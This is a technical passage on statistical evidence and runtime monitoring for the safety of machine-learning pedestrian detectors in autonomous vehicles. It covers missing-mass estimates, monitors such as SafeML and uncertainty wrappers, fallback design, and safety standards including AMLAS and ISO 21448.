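The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10 percent on the failure rate when 30 foggy-night frames contain no failures. This is the same as the detector's failure rate in fog in the earlier risk calculation. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent, developers would need about 3,000 frames without a failure.

The frames have to be independent. If the 30 frames come from three drives, with ten nearly identical frames from each, they are worth little more than three trials. The exact upper bound for three trials is 63 percent.

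The rule also limits how common a missing condition can be. The 10,000 training frames include no foggy nights with heavy occlusion on motorways. If the frames are independent draws from the conditions of use, this combination makes up at most 0.03 percent of encounters, at 95 percent confidence. That figure applies to one condition chosen in advance. Developers who first look for empty cells and then calculate a bound for each need a correction for the number of conditions, k. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, gives the standard one:

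p ≤ −ln(0.05/k) / n

For the 108 cells and 10,000 frames, the bound rises to 0.077 percent. The standard correction requires knowing the number of conditions, k, and its bound grows with k. Painsky derives another bound that does not depend on k. He limits the sum of the r-th powers of the probabilities of the unseen conditions, which for large r depends mainly on the largest probability, and then chooses the r that gives the lowest bound. For 10,000 frames, the result is about 0.1 percent, which is lower than the bound from the standard correction when there are more than about 1,000 conditions.

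These bounds apply to each missing condition separately. If many conditions are missing, their total probability can be much higher.

### The road-safety calculation

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to whole vehicles. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died on the roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that autonomous vehicles have a fatality rate no higher than this, developers would need:

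n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. A single fatality during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 percent is much harder, because developers would need to observe about 96 fatalities. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so just under 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

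The calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a message to a system-safety mailing list, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who states this assumption and defends the conclusion for cases where accident-free driving is the only evidence. Strictly speaking, developers who retrain the detector after 100 million miles have a new system and must start counting again. Miles driven in sunshine also provide no direct evidence of how the system performs in fog.

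*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) proposes that testers decide when to stop based on how much residual risk they will accept. It still describes ultra-high reliability as impossible to demonstrate through testing alone, and does not resolve how to estimate the distribution of scenarios a system encounters in use.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Missing mass is the total probability, in use, of the conditions that the data never contain. The Good-Turing estimate of it is the share of examples whose condition occurs exactly once:

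G₀ = (number of conditions seen exactly once) / m

where m is the number of examples. To see why this works, set one frame aside and check whether its condition occurs in any of the others. If it does not, the condition would have been new had this frame come last. Repeating this for every frame gives the share of frames that would have been new, which is exactly the share whose condition occurs once.

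No combination of the four original tags occurs exactly once in the pedestrian detector's data, so the estimated missing mass is zero, even though two of the 108 combinations are missing. If the developers add tags for distance, clothing and what the person is carrying, and 12 of the new combinations each occur in exactly one frame, the estimate becomes 12/10,000, or 0.12 percent.

McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, recount how Alan Turing developed Good-Turing estimation while breaking Enigma, the German navy's cipher. Operators picked three-letter sequences from a book, which was more likely to fall open at some pages than others. Turing wanted to estimate the chance that the current sequence had already appeared.

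The method also applies to conditions seen k times. Their total probability is approximately:

G_k = (k + 1) / (m − k) · (number of conditions seen k + 1 times)

If four combinations occur exactly twice, the 12 that occur once have an estimated total probability of 2 × 4/9,999, or 0.08 percent. They make up 0.12 percent of the data, so they are probably rarer in use than in the data.

### How far the estimate could be off

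On average, the Good-Turing estimate is almost exactly right. McAllester and Schapire show that its expected value differs from that of the missing mass by at most 1/m, which is 0.01 percentage points for 10,000 frames. A particular sample can be further off by chance. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass M₀ satisfies:

M₀ ≤ G₀ + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ) / m)

For 10,000 frames and 95 percent confidence, the second term is 9.2 percentage points, so the guaranteed upper limit is about 9.3 percent, nearly 80 times the estimate of 0.12 percent. Reducing the second term to one percentage point would take about 850,000 independent frames.

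Combining part of McAllester and Schapire's proof with a result stated in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) lowers the guaranteed limit to about 4.8 percent. The typical error is smaller. Acharya, Bao and colleagues calculated that the estimate's mean squared error is at most about 0.608/n for large samples, where n is the sample size. With 10,000 frames, this gives a typical error of at most about 0.8 percentage points.

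The true missing mass in this example is probably much closer to 0.12 percent than to 9.3 percent. If collections of this size had an average missing mass of 9 percent, they would contain at least 900 one-off combinations on average, but this one contains 12. The guaranteed limit is high because it holds for every possible distribution and adds the same margin whatever the number of one-off combinations.

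### Frames from the same drive

All these results assume independent examples, but a camera records many similar frames in a row. If a car passes one person carrying a mattress, the person may appear in 40 frames. The condition then doesn't count as a one-off, even though the car encountered it only once, so the Good-Turing estimate will be too low.

Suppose the 10,000 frames come from 100 drives. Twelve combinations occur in only one frame each. Another 40 each occur in several frames of a single drive, 588 frames in total. To estimate the chance that a frame from a new drive will show a new combination, the developers should count all 600 frames whose combination appears in no other drive. This raises the estimate from 0.12 to 6 percent.

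Making the sample independent would also make the guarantee much weaker. If the drives themselves are independent, developers could do this by choosing one random frame from each drive. They would then have only 100 examples, and the McAllester-Schapire bound would add 92 percentage points to the estimate.

*Just Wing It* (2024) offers a correction for a single long sequence in which each state depends on the one before it. For each example, the method ignores nearby examples and checks whether the same condition occurs anywhere else. The window of ignored examples has to be long enough for the dependence to fade, but too long a window discards useful data. For separate drives, the natural window is the whole drive, though even this is not enough if all 100 drives follow the same route.

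### How the list changes the estimate

The missing mass depends on how finely developers describe the conditions. The Good-Turing estimate would be 100 percent if they added so many tags that every frame had its own combination, and zero if they kept only one tag, for day, dusk or night.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, examined this effect with a related measure. Blind-spot mass is the total probability of all conditions with fewer than τ examples:

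B(τ) = Σ P(x), over all conditions x with fewer than τ examples

With τ = 1, blind-spot mass equals the missing mass. It was calculated for 1,533 five-second recordings of people wearing motion sensors. Classifying the recordings only by activity, such as walking, gave 14 conditions. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Blind-spot mass increased with each addition, although the recordings were the same. A coarse list of conditions therefore tends to understate how much of the system's use has little support in the data.

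Their main result is that blind-spot mass at τ = 5 was about 95 percent in two very different fields, wearable sensors and hospital admissions. Pal and colleagues see this as evidence of a general property of machine learning. But the figure depends heavily on how finely they divided the conditions. For the hospital data, it means that about 95 percent of just 275 admissions had a diagnosis category shared with at most three others, which is unsurprising when there are many categories.

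Pal and colleagues also calculated their results from observed shares, not with the Good-Turing formula. This gives any condition that never occurs in the data an estimated probability of zero, so the results leave out the missing mass. Neighbouring recordings in the public motion-sensor data overlap by half, so they are not independent.

They also write overall accuracy as a weighted sum of accuracy in well-supported conditions and accuracy in all others, and from this derive what they call a limit on accuracy. It is a limit only if developers know that accuracy in the other conditions is low.

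### A probability without a description

The Good-Turing formula uses only how often each condition occurs. Swapping the names of the conditions would not change the result, so the result contains no information about what is missing. A missing mass of 0.12 percent could be one condition that occurs in 0.12 percent of encounters, or 1,200 conditions that each occur in one encounter in a million. The missing conditions could be harmless, or the detector could fail in all of them.

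Developers can still use the estimate to put an upper bound on the risk, as they can with the exposure of a listed condition. Unseen conditions with a total probability of 0.12 percent add at most 0.0012 to the probability of failure. This is more than four times the 0.00026 that clear days and foggy nights with heavy occlusion contributed together in the earlier example. At the guaranteed limit of 9.3 percent, unseen conditions could add up to 0.093. To show that the real contribution is smaller, developers have to identify the missing conditions and test the system in them.

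Engineers can go through the empty cells for listed parameters and test the most plausible ones. They cannot do this for conditions that depend on unlisted parameters, which have no cells and are not included in the missing mass.

### Many hazards that are each very rare

Test drivers might find unlisted conditions by driving until something goes wrong, after which engineers fix the problem and the drivers continue. How well this works depends on how many kinds of hazard there are. Imagine two places where a car meets a surprise every 10,000 miles on average:

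- In the first, there are 10 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100,000 miles.
- In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once every billion miles.

The company drives a million miles in each place, and its engineers fix every kind of surprise the cars meet. In the first place, the cars meet each kind about ten times, so the engineers almost certainly fix all of them. In the second, the cars meet about 100 surprises, nearly all of different kinds. Fixing these leaves about 99,900 kinds unfixed, so the rate of surprises falls by only 0.1 percent.

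The second place has a heavy-tailed distribution of hazards, in which rare kinds are so numerous that their combined probability remains large. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing each failure that occurs. Developers can look for signs of a heavy tail with the Good-Turing estimate, which uses the number of kinds of surprise seen exactly once. Hardly any kinds are seen exactly once in the first of the two places, but nearly all are in the second, which correctly indicates that most of the danger there is still unseen.

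Predicting how the rate of surprises will fall over the next billion miles requires the further assumption that hazards too rare to have appeared follow the same pattern as those already seen. A million miles of driving provides little evidence about individual hazards that occur once in a billion miles. The pattern can also change as new vehicles, clothing and street layouts appear.

Koopman uses the lottery to show why rare events matter. A sample of a million Powerball tickets will almost certainly not include the most important outcome, the grand prize. By the rule of three, such a sample shows only that the chance of winning it is below about 3 in a million, when the actual chance is about 1 in 292 million. Koopman doubts that developers will solve the heavy-tail problem in the foreseeable future and expects robotaxis to depend on remote human assistants, which means the car has to recognise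 when it needs help.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme-value methods estimate the probability of events more extreme than any in the data. Instead of counting only collisions, engineers measure how close each encounter came to one, for instance by the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian. They choose a threshold u and fit a curve to the encounters with smaller gaps. The usual curve is the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the probability that such an encounter comes closer than u by more than y is approximately:

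(1 + ξ · y/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

In a hypothetical test of 10,000 encounters, the car comes within 2 metres of a pedestrian 100 times but never hits anyone. The fitted scale is 0.25 metres. A collision corresponds to y = 2 metres, so the probability of a collision per encounter is the formula's value at 2 metres multiplied by 1 percent, the share of encounters that are near misses.

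| Shape ξ | Estimated probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 0 | 1 in 300,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 36,000 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data can hardly distinguish between the three shapes. Yet the highest estimate is about 27,000 times the lowest. The rule of three, which uses only the absence of collisions, gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. Any lower figure depends on assuming that the curve fitted to the near misses continues unchanged to a gap of zero.

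Extrapolating from near misses to collisions is plausible if collisions are more extreme versions of the same events, as when a car brakes slightly too late, but not if they have a different cause. For example, if the detector does not recognise a person carrying a mattress, the car may not brake at all, and the gaps in thousands of ordinary encounters provide no information about this failure. Extreme-value methods can therefore help with rare outcomes of familiar conditions, but not with an unlisted condition that never appeared in the test.

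### The 2018 crash in Tempe

A system's design can omit a condition that is common on the road. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records that she was crossing outside a crosswalk.

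Fortune (2019) reported from investigation documents that the car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, when she had not yet entered the car's lane. According to the passages quoted by Streetsblog (2019), the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and could not correctly predict her path. According to the documents, the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

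According to these passages, the failure came from the system's design, not its training data. If the design allows the label "pedestrian" only near a crosswalk, adding frames of people crossing elsewhere will not help until engineers change the design. A count of the training data could have drawn attention to the problem only if someone had thought to tag whether each pedestrian was near a crosswalk, and that person could also have questioned the design directly.

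Adding data may also fail to fix failures in a known condition. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He speculates that the difficulty may come from end-to-end learning, in which developers train the system as a whole and cannot easily work out which examples would correct an unwanted behavior.

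## Checking live inputs against the training data

Measurements of the training set are also useful after release. If a car stores a summary of its training data, software can compare live inputs with that summary and trigger a fallback, such as slowing down, when they differ too much. This check can catch conditions that nobody listed in advance, but only if they change something the software measures.

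*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a recogniser for European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign with few training images is inside the ODD but falls in a gap in the data. The model may also have failed to learn a sign for which it had plenty of images. Comparing inputs with the training data can reveal the Chinese sign and the rare European one, but not the sign the model failed to learn.

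### Comparing a window of inputs with SafeML

Aslansefat and colleagues introduced *SafeML* in 2020 as a monitor for classifiers of any type. It works in four steps:

1. **Store the training distributions.** For every feature and class, developers store a cumulative curve F_train(x), the share of training examples with a value of at most x.
2. **Collect a window of live inputs.** The true labels are unknown in use, so the monitor groups the inputs by the class the model assigns and computes the same curves, F_live(x).
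3. **Compute a distance.** One option is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the two curves. Unlike KL divergence, it needs no bins.
4. **Compare it with a threshold.** Below the threshold, the system trusts the model. Slightly above it, the monitor can collect more inputs. Far above it, the system switches to a fallback or asks the driver to take over.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is:

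D = max over x of |F_train(x) − F_live(x)|

Suppose 20 percent of the pedestrian detector's training frames have a brightness of 60 or less, but 90 percent of the frames in a live window do. D is then at least 0.7, so with a threshold of 0.3, the car would switch to its fallback.

The first tests also used the distance to estimate a classifier's accuracy without labels. On an artificial data set whose classes no straight line can separate, the estimate for a linear classifier was 77 percent, but its true accuracy averaged 59 percent and was 51 percent in the worst of ten test rounds. For four better classifiers, the estimates were about 93 percent and the true accuracy in the worst round was between 97 and 100 percent. The estimate was therefore too high for the one classifier that should have caused an alarm. These tests drew training and test examples from the same data sets, so they did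 not show how well the distance detects unfamiliar conditions.

### The delay that a window imposes

*SafeML* did not specify how many inputs a window needs. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) calculated the number with a power analysis, which gives the sample size needed to detect a difference of a given size. Its classifiers labelled a simulated car's driving as safe, moderate or dangerous. The analysis gave 91 samples, which the researchers increased to 120 to add a margin and match their batches. At 30 frames per second, a batch takes four seconds.

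A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 56 metres during a four-second batch. If fog begins halfway through a batch, the first batch with fog in every frame ends six seconds after the fog began, when the car has covered 83 metres. The power analysis also assumes that samples are independent, but consecutive frames are not.

The delay matters little for fog that lasts an hour, but a window can miss a brief hazard. If a person carrying a mattress is visible for one second, they appear in 30 of the 120 frames. Those frames can change D by at most 0.25, which may not be enough to bring it to the threshold of 0.3. A shorter window would react faster but would produce more differences due to chance.

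Farhad and colleagues found that misclassified samples were roughly three to four times as far from the training data as correctly classified ones. In a second test, they left one class of traffic sign out of the training set, and a suitable threshold completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. But they had sorted the samples into correct and incorrect groups before measuring the distances. A window of live inputs mixes the two, and a single unfamiliar sign may appear among many familiar ones.

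*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists later versions of *SafeML* for images, time series and regression, and one that measures distances in a network's last layer. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes choosing the threshold as a challenge.

### Error rates for groups of situations

An uncertainty wrapper estimates the probability that a single output is wrong, so it doesn't have to collect a window of data first. The estimate also shows how serious the problem is, whereas most runtime monitors report only whether a constraint has been violated, as *CUBICS* (2026) notes.

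Developers choose quality factors that the car can measure, such as darkness, fog and blur. A decision tree then divides labelled calibration examples, which the model did not see in training, into groups called leaves. Examples in the same leaf have similar quality and similar error rates.

Second, they give each leaf an upper bound on its error rate. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls an estimate dependable if it is a justified upper bound at a stated confidence level.

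Third, they estimate the probability that the system is outside its intended scope. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) mentions location, weather and time of day as possible evidence.

If the wrapper assumes that every output outside the scope is wrong, the total uncertainty is:

u = 1 − (1 − q) · (1 − s)

Here q is the leaf's upper bound and s is the probability of being outside the scope. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 30 pedestrians in 300 calibration frames from foggy nights with heavy occlusion. The observed error rate is 10 percent, and the upper bound at 95 percent confidence is 13.3 percent. If the car's position and sensors indicate a 5 percent chance that it has left its scope, then:

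u = 1 − (1 − 0.133) · (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.176

The table compares this result with a smaller set of foggy frames and with clear days.

| Situation | Errors in calibration | Upper bound q | Outside scope s | Total u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Foggy night with heavy occlusion | 30 in 300 | 13.3% | 5% | 17.6% |
| The same, with fewer frames | 3 in 30 | 24% | 5% | 28% |

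Sparse data make the system more cautious. With an alarm threshold of 20 percent and the same observed error rate, the car would continue normally if the developers had 300 foggy frames but use its fallback if they had only 30. On clear days, nearly all the uncertainty comes from s, which is also harder to estimate because developers have few examples from outside the scope.

The bound q is an average over a leaf, so if no quality factor describes what people are carrying, a person carrying a mattress on a clear day gets the low estimate for clear days. The tree also creates hard boundaries between leaves, so a slight increase in fog can suddenly raise the estimate. It may also be uncertain which leaf applies, a problem *CUBICS* raises for conditions such as rain and night.

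Farhad and colleagues compare *SafeML* with the wrapper's scope check. Developers could use *SafeML* to detect lasting changes in the surroundings and the wrapper to assess individual frames. The Feature Space Partitioning Tree and the kernel-based ODD also score individual inputs, but by closeness to the data rather than by a measured error rate.

### Uncertainty from the model itself

Engineers can also estimate uncertainty from how much a model's answers vary. In Monte Carlo dropout, the software runs the same image through the network many times and switches off a different random selection of its units each time. In a deep ensemble, developers train several copies of the network from different random starting points. If the copies' steering angles for an image are y₁ to y_N, with mean ȳ, the uncertainty is their variance:

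σ² = (1/N) · Σ (y_i − ȳ)²

Both methods check an input against the training data only indirectly, by relying on the answers to diverge where the data did not determine what the network should do. But all members of an ensemble learn from the same examples, so they can make the same mistake. If no training frame shows a person carrying a mattress, all five members of an ensemble may classify the road as clear with high confidence when such a person is on it.

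Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested both methods on 265 failures in a driving simulator. The car steered with DAVE-2, a small lane-keeping network from 2016, trained in sunny conditions. Some failures occurred in extreme darkness or weather and others in milder rain, fog or snow. The rest occurred in sunshine, with deliberately faulty versions of the network. Grewal and colleagues checked for an alarm one, two and three seconds before the car left the road.

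They compared the two methods with SelfOracle, a data-based monitor that measures how badly an autoencoder reconstructs an image, and with ThirdEye, which examines the parts of the image that influence the steering. The table gives averages over the three warning times.

| Method | Failures predicted, extreme conditions | Failures predicted, moderate conditions | Failures predicted, faulty networks | Share of alarms that were correct |
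|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 89% | 92% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96% | 83% | 95% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 95% | 84% | 57% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 94% | 75% | 95% | 24% |

SelfOracle did well in unfamiliar weather but predicted only 57 percent of the failures of faulty networks, probably because the sunny images resembled its training data. Predicting failures earlier was harder for every method. The ensemble of five predicted all failures one second ahead and 84 percent three seconds ahead, while SelfOracle fell from 94 to 64 percent. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier simulator studies in which three seconds were enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour. A four-second *SafeML* window would be too long for a hazard that develops within three seconds.

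The results probably overstate how well all the methods work, because the table uses the alarm threshold that worked best for each one on these same failures. Grewal and colleagues retrained DAVE-2 to obtain the uncertainty scores, but the images came from recordings made for earlier studies, so the ensembles seem to have scored drives steered by other networks. When a faulty network was steering, their scores may have reflected the car's unusual position on the road.

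### A 2026 comparison on runway images

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three kinds of monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the specified ranges.
- A data monitor checks whether an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges fall within the usual range of the training images.
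- A model monitor checks whether values inside the network resemble those it produced for correct detections in training.

The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training set. The network made an error on 20.2 percent of them. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
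|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% | 20% |
| Data | 19.1% | 20% | 19% |
| Model | 10.6% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 39% |

The data monitor was hardly better than chance, since rejecting 19.1 percent of images at random would catch about 19 percent of the errors. The model monitor caught errors at nearly twice the rate expected by chance. With all three monitors in use, the error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 percent. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

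They then altered the images. In the heaviest artificial fog, the data monitor caught 96 percent of the errors, but it also rejected 94 percent of the correct outputs. It detected the fog but could not distinguish the network's errors from its correct outputs. Moderate "frosted" blur almost doubled the network's error rate, to 38.6 percent, yet the data monitor still rejected only about 19 percent of the images. Its four measurements evidently did not register this kind of blur.

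The model monitor missed most errors under the strongest random noise. The network was wrong on 82 percent of these images, and the model monitor caught only 6 percent of the errors, while the data monitor rejected every image. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the model monitor on the rest.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

Lowering an alarm threshold catches more hazards but causes more false alarms. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the ideal monitor as one that makes the system safer without making it less available. This is difficult in practice because hazards are rare.

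Grewal and colleagues set their thresholds by choosing an expected rate of false alarms in normal driving. For the ensembles, they allowed one in 1,000 windows, or 3.6 false alarms per hour with one-second windows. SelfOracle and dropout worked best at one in 100, or 36 per hour, and ThirdEye at one in 20, or 180 per hour. The shares of correct alarms in the driving table come from a test set full of failures. Failures are much rarer on real roads, so most alarms there would be false, even with the large ensemble's threshold.

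*Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses drone data with about 76 safe periods for every unsafe one. At this ratio, a monitor that catches 90 percent of unsafe periods and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of safe ones would produce 3.8 false alarms for every 0.9 correct ones, so only 19 percent of its alarms would be correct.

Ayotunde and colleagues' own monitor learns from labelled examples of unsafe behaviour. To get more of these examples, they relabel some safe periods with unusually erratic motion as unsafe before training. The F1 score combines the share of hazards caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The monitor scored 0.80 for drones and 0.52 for a four-legged robot in a forest, while the best competing predictors scored 0.14 and 0.04 lower. The researchers point out that uncertain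 behaviour differs from unsafe behaviour. For example, a drone can fly smoothly while much too close to an obstacle.

### When conformal guarantees lapse

Conformal prediction, which sets the threshold of the kernel-based ODD, can also replace a model's single answer with a set of possible answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that this set is guaranteed to contain the truth with a probability the user chooses, such as 90 percent, regardless of the model or the distribution of the data.

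To build the sets, developers score how poorly the correct answer fits the model's output on each of n held-back calibration examples. They then sort the scores in ascending order. For a 90 percent guarantee, the threshold is the score at position 0.9 · (n + 1), rounded up. For a live input, the set contains every answer that scores at or below this threshold. If the set contains both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", the car can treat the result as an alarm.

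As with the kernel-based ODD, the guarantee requires that the calibration examples and the new input be interchangeable. A new input is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of scores. If the car enters fog absent from the calibration data, nearly all its scores may rank near the top, and the sets will contain the true answer less often than guaranteed. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that conformal methods may lose their validity under such a shift unless developers extend them.

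A change in the mix of familiar conditions alone can break the guarantee. Suppose that 5 percent of the calibration frames show night scenes, and that the sets contain the truth for 92 percent of other frames but only 52 percent of night frames. Overall coverage is then 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 52 = 90 percent, the guaranteed level. If a quarter of driving is at night, coverage falls to 82 percent, and during a single night drive it is 52 percent, even though the night frames themselves have not changed.

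Developers can correct for a known change in the mix of conditions by weighting the calibration examples, but this doesn't work for conditions with no calibration examples. An uncertainty wrapper handles a changing mix better because each leaf has its own bound, so if there is more night driving, the car uses the night leaf more often. But a leaf's bound no longer holds if the live inputs in that leaf stop resembling its calibration data.

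### What the fallback must be able to do

*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) describes withholding a classifier's output when a monitor raises an alarm. This turns a wrong output into a missing one, which the rest of the system can detect and manage more easily. If ε is the original error rate and φ_m is the share of all outputs that are wrong and withheld, the remaining error rate is ε − φ_m. The monitor also withholds some correct outputs, which make up a share φ_c of all outputs.

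Whether this makes the system safer depends on what happens when an output is missing. Let H be the average harm from acting on a wrong output and h the average harm from using the fallback. If acting on correct outputs causes no harm, the alarm reduces total harm only when:

φ_m · H > (φ_m + φ_c) · h

For the three runway monitors together, φ_m is 0.097 and φ_c is 0.311, so the fallback must cause less than 24 percent as much harm as acting on a wrong output. For the model monitor alone, the limit is 38 percent, because a smaller share of its alarms are false.

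The fallback also has to work in the time that remains. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour. If the monitor first takes four seconds to fill its window of inputs, the car travels 72 metres in total, which is too far if fog limits visibility to 50 metres. The alarm can still help if the car slows as soon as it detects the fog, before any pedestrian comes into view. Handing control to a driver who has not been watching the road also takes time.

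A fallback that relies on the same camera image may fail for the same reason as the detector, so it needs another source of information or an action that is safe without one. The action must also suit the condition that caused the alarm. A car that stops in a motorway lane in thick fog could be hit from behind, and the fog may last longer than the car can safely wait. Developers therefore have to test the fallback in the rare conditions where they do not trust the detector.

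Hodge and colleagues call for an update strategy that defines the immediate response to an alert, assesses its impact and sets out how to correct the problem. If the car saves the inputs that caused each alert, developers can label them and add those that fill a gap to the training data. This method misses inputs that fall in a gap but trigger no alert.

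## What safety standards ask of the data, and how much is enough

Before developers can deploy a safety-critical system, they usually have to convince a regulator or an independent assessor that it is safe enough. Measurements of the training data are part of the evidence. The main standards and guidelines call for complete and representative data, but most leave developers to decide how much is enough and to justify their choice.

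### Where a coverage figure enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control require one, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Developers break the main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on a specific piece of evidence, such as a test result. They also state the assumptions under which the argument holds.

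Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector have collected more data and now have at least 50 training frames for each of the 108 combinations. They want to use this figure to argue that the detector is acceptably safe on foggy nights. On its own, the figure shows only that the data meet a requirement the developers set themselves. The argument also needs these claims:

- Weather, light, road type and occlusion are the parameters that matter.
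- The tags are correct.
- Fifty frames are enough for the detector to learn each condition.
- The frames resemble what the cars' cameras will record in use.
- Tests on separate data show an acceptable failure rate in each condition.
- The car recognises when it has left these conditions and responds safely.

Coverage can be 100 percent even if every claim on this list is false.

### The four data properties in AMLAS

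Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed a method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Developers use it to build a safety case for a learned component alongside the component itself. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment.

In the data stage, developers have to show both that their requirements for the data are sufficient and that the data meet them. A coverage figure is evidence only that the data meet the requirements. To show that the requirements are sufficient, developers write a justification, which may need expert review and statistical analysis.

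The requirements cover four properties. Paterson and colleagues illustrate them with a recogniser for British road signs.

| Property | Meaning | Example requirement | How the example meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the operating environment and the system's equipment | All signs in the images are used on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so developers remove signs not used in the UK |
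| Completeness | The data contain the conditions that could affect the component | Images of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign | Developers add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| Balance | Each class has enough examples | Equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code | Developers merge rare wildlife signs into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs |
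| Accuracy | Errors from collection, processing and labelling stay within set limits | Each box contains the whole stop sign, including any hidden part | Developers train the annotators and check random samples |

The six features in the completeness requirement have three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations before developers remove those that cannot occur. The requirement does not specify how many images each combination needs. Paterson and colleagues report that there were too few images with heavy rain, but they do not say how many would have been enough.

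Developers can meet the balance requirement without improving the data. Merging the wildlife signs into one class, for example, evens out the class sizes but adds no images. This is harmless if the car should respond to all wildlife signs in the same way, but if some need a different response, the merged class hides a gap in the data.

For verification data, AMLAS instead calls for an independent collection process and a deliberate emphasis on difficult but realistic cases, so these data need not be balanced or complete.

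### EASA's objectives and its new rules

According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA's Objective DA-04 requires applicants to record their quality requirements for the training, validation and test data, including completeness, representativeness and where the data came from. Objective DM-08 requires them to verify that the test data cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness, but EASA does not define what level is necessary.

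Stefani and colleagues also link LM-16 to two-way coverage of the ODD parameters. The pedestrian detector's original data would have passed this check, even though it included no foggy nights with heavy occlusion on motorways.

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it opened a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, for three months of public comment and planned a second for 2026 (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). By September 2026, it had not published its responses to the comments or the second proposal (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). EASA did update its guidance in June 2026. Its 2026 summary of its approach includes controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on the data's quality and representativeness.

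### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. A triggering condition is one that exposes a weakness in the system during use, such as fog that makes a detector miss a pedestrian. Developers try to find as many of these conditions as possible in advance so that they can deal with them.

ISO 21448 requires acceptance criteria for each safety goal, which developers can express as an acceptable accident rate. This leads them to set a number for accidents, but not for data. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany, connects data to accidents by treating the data set as part of a learned component's specification. A gap in the data is then a gap in the specification, and the standard treats an insufficient specification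 as a possible cause of hazards.

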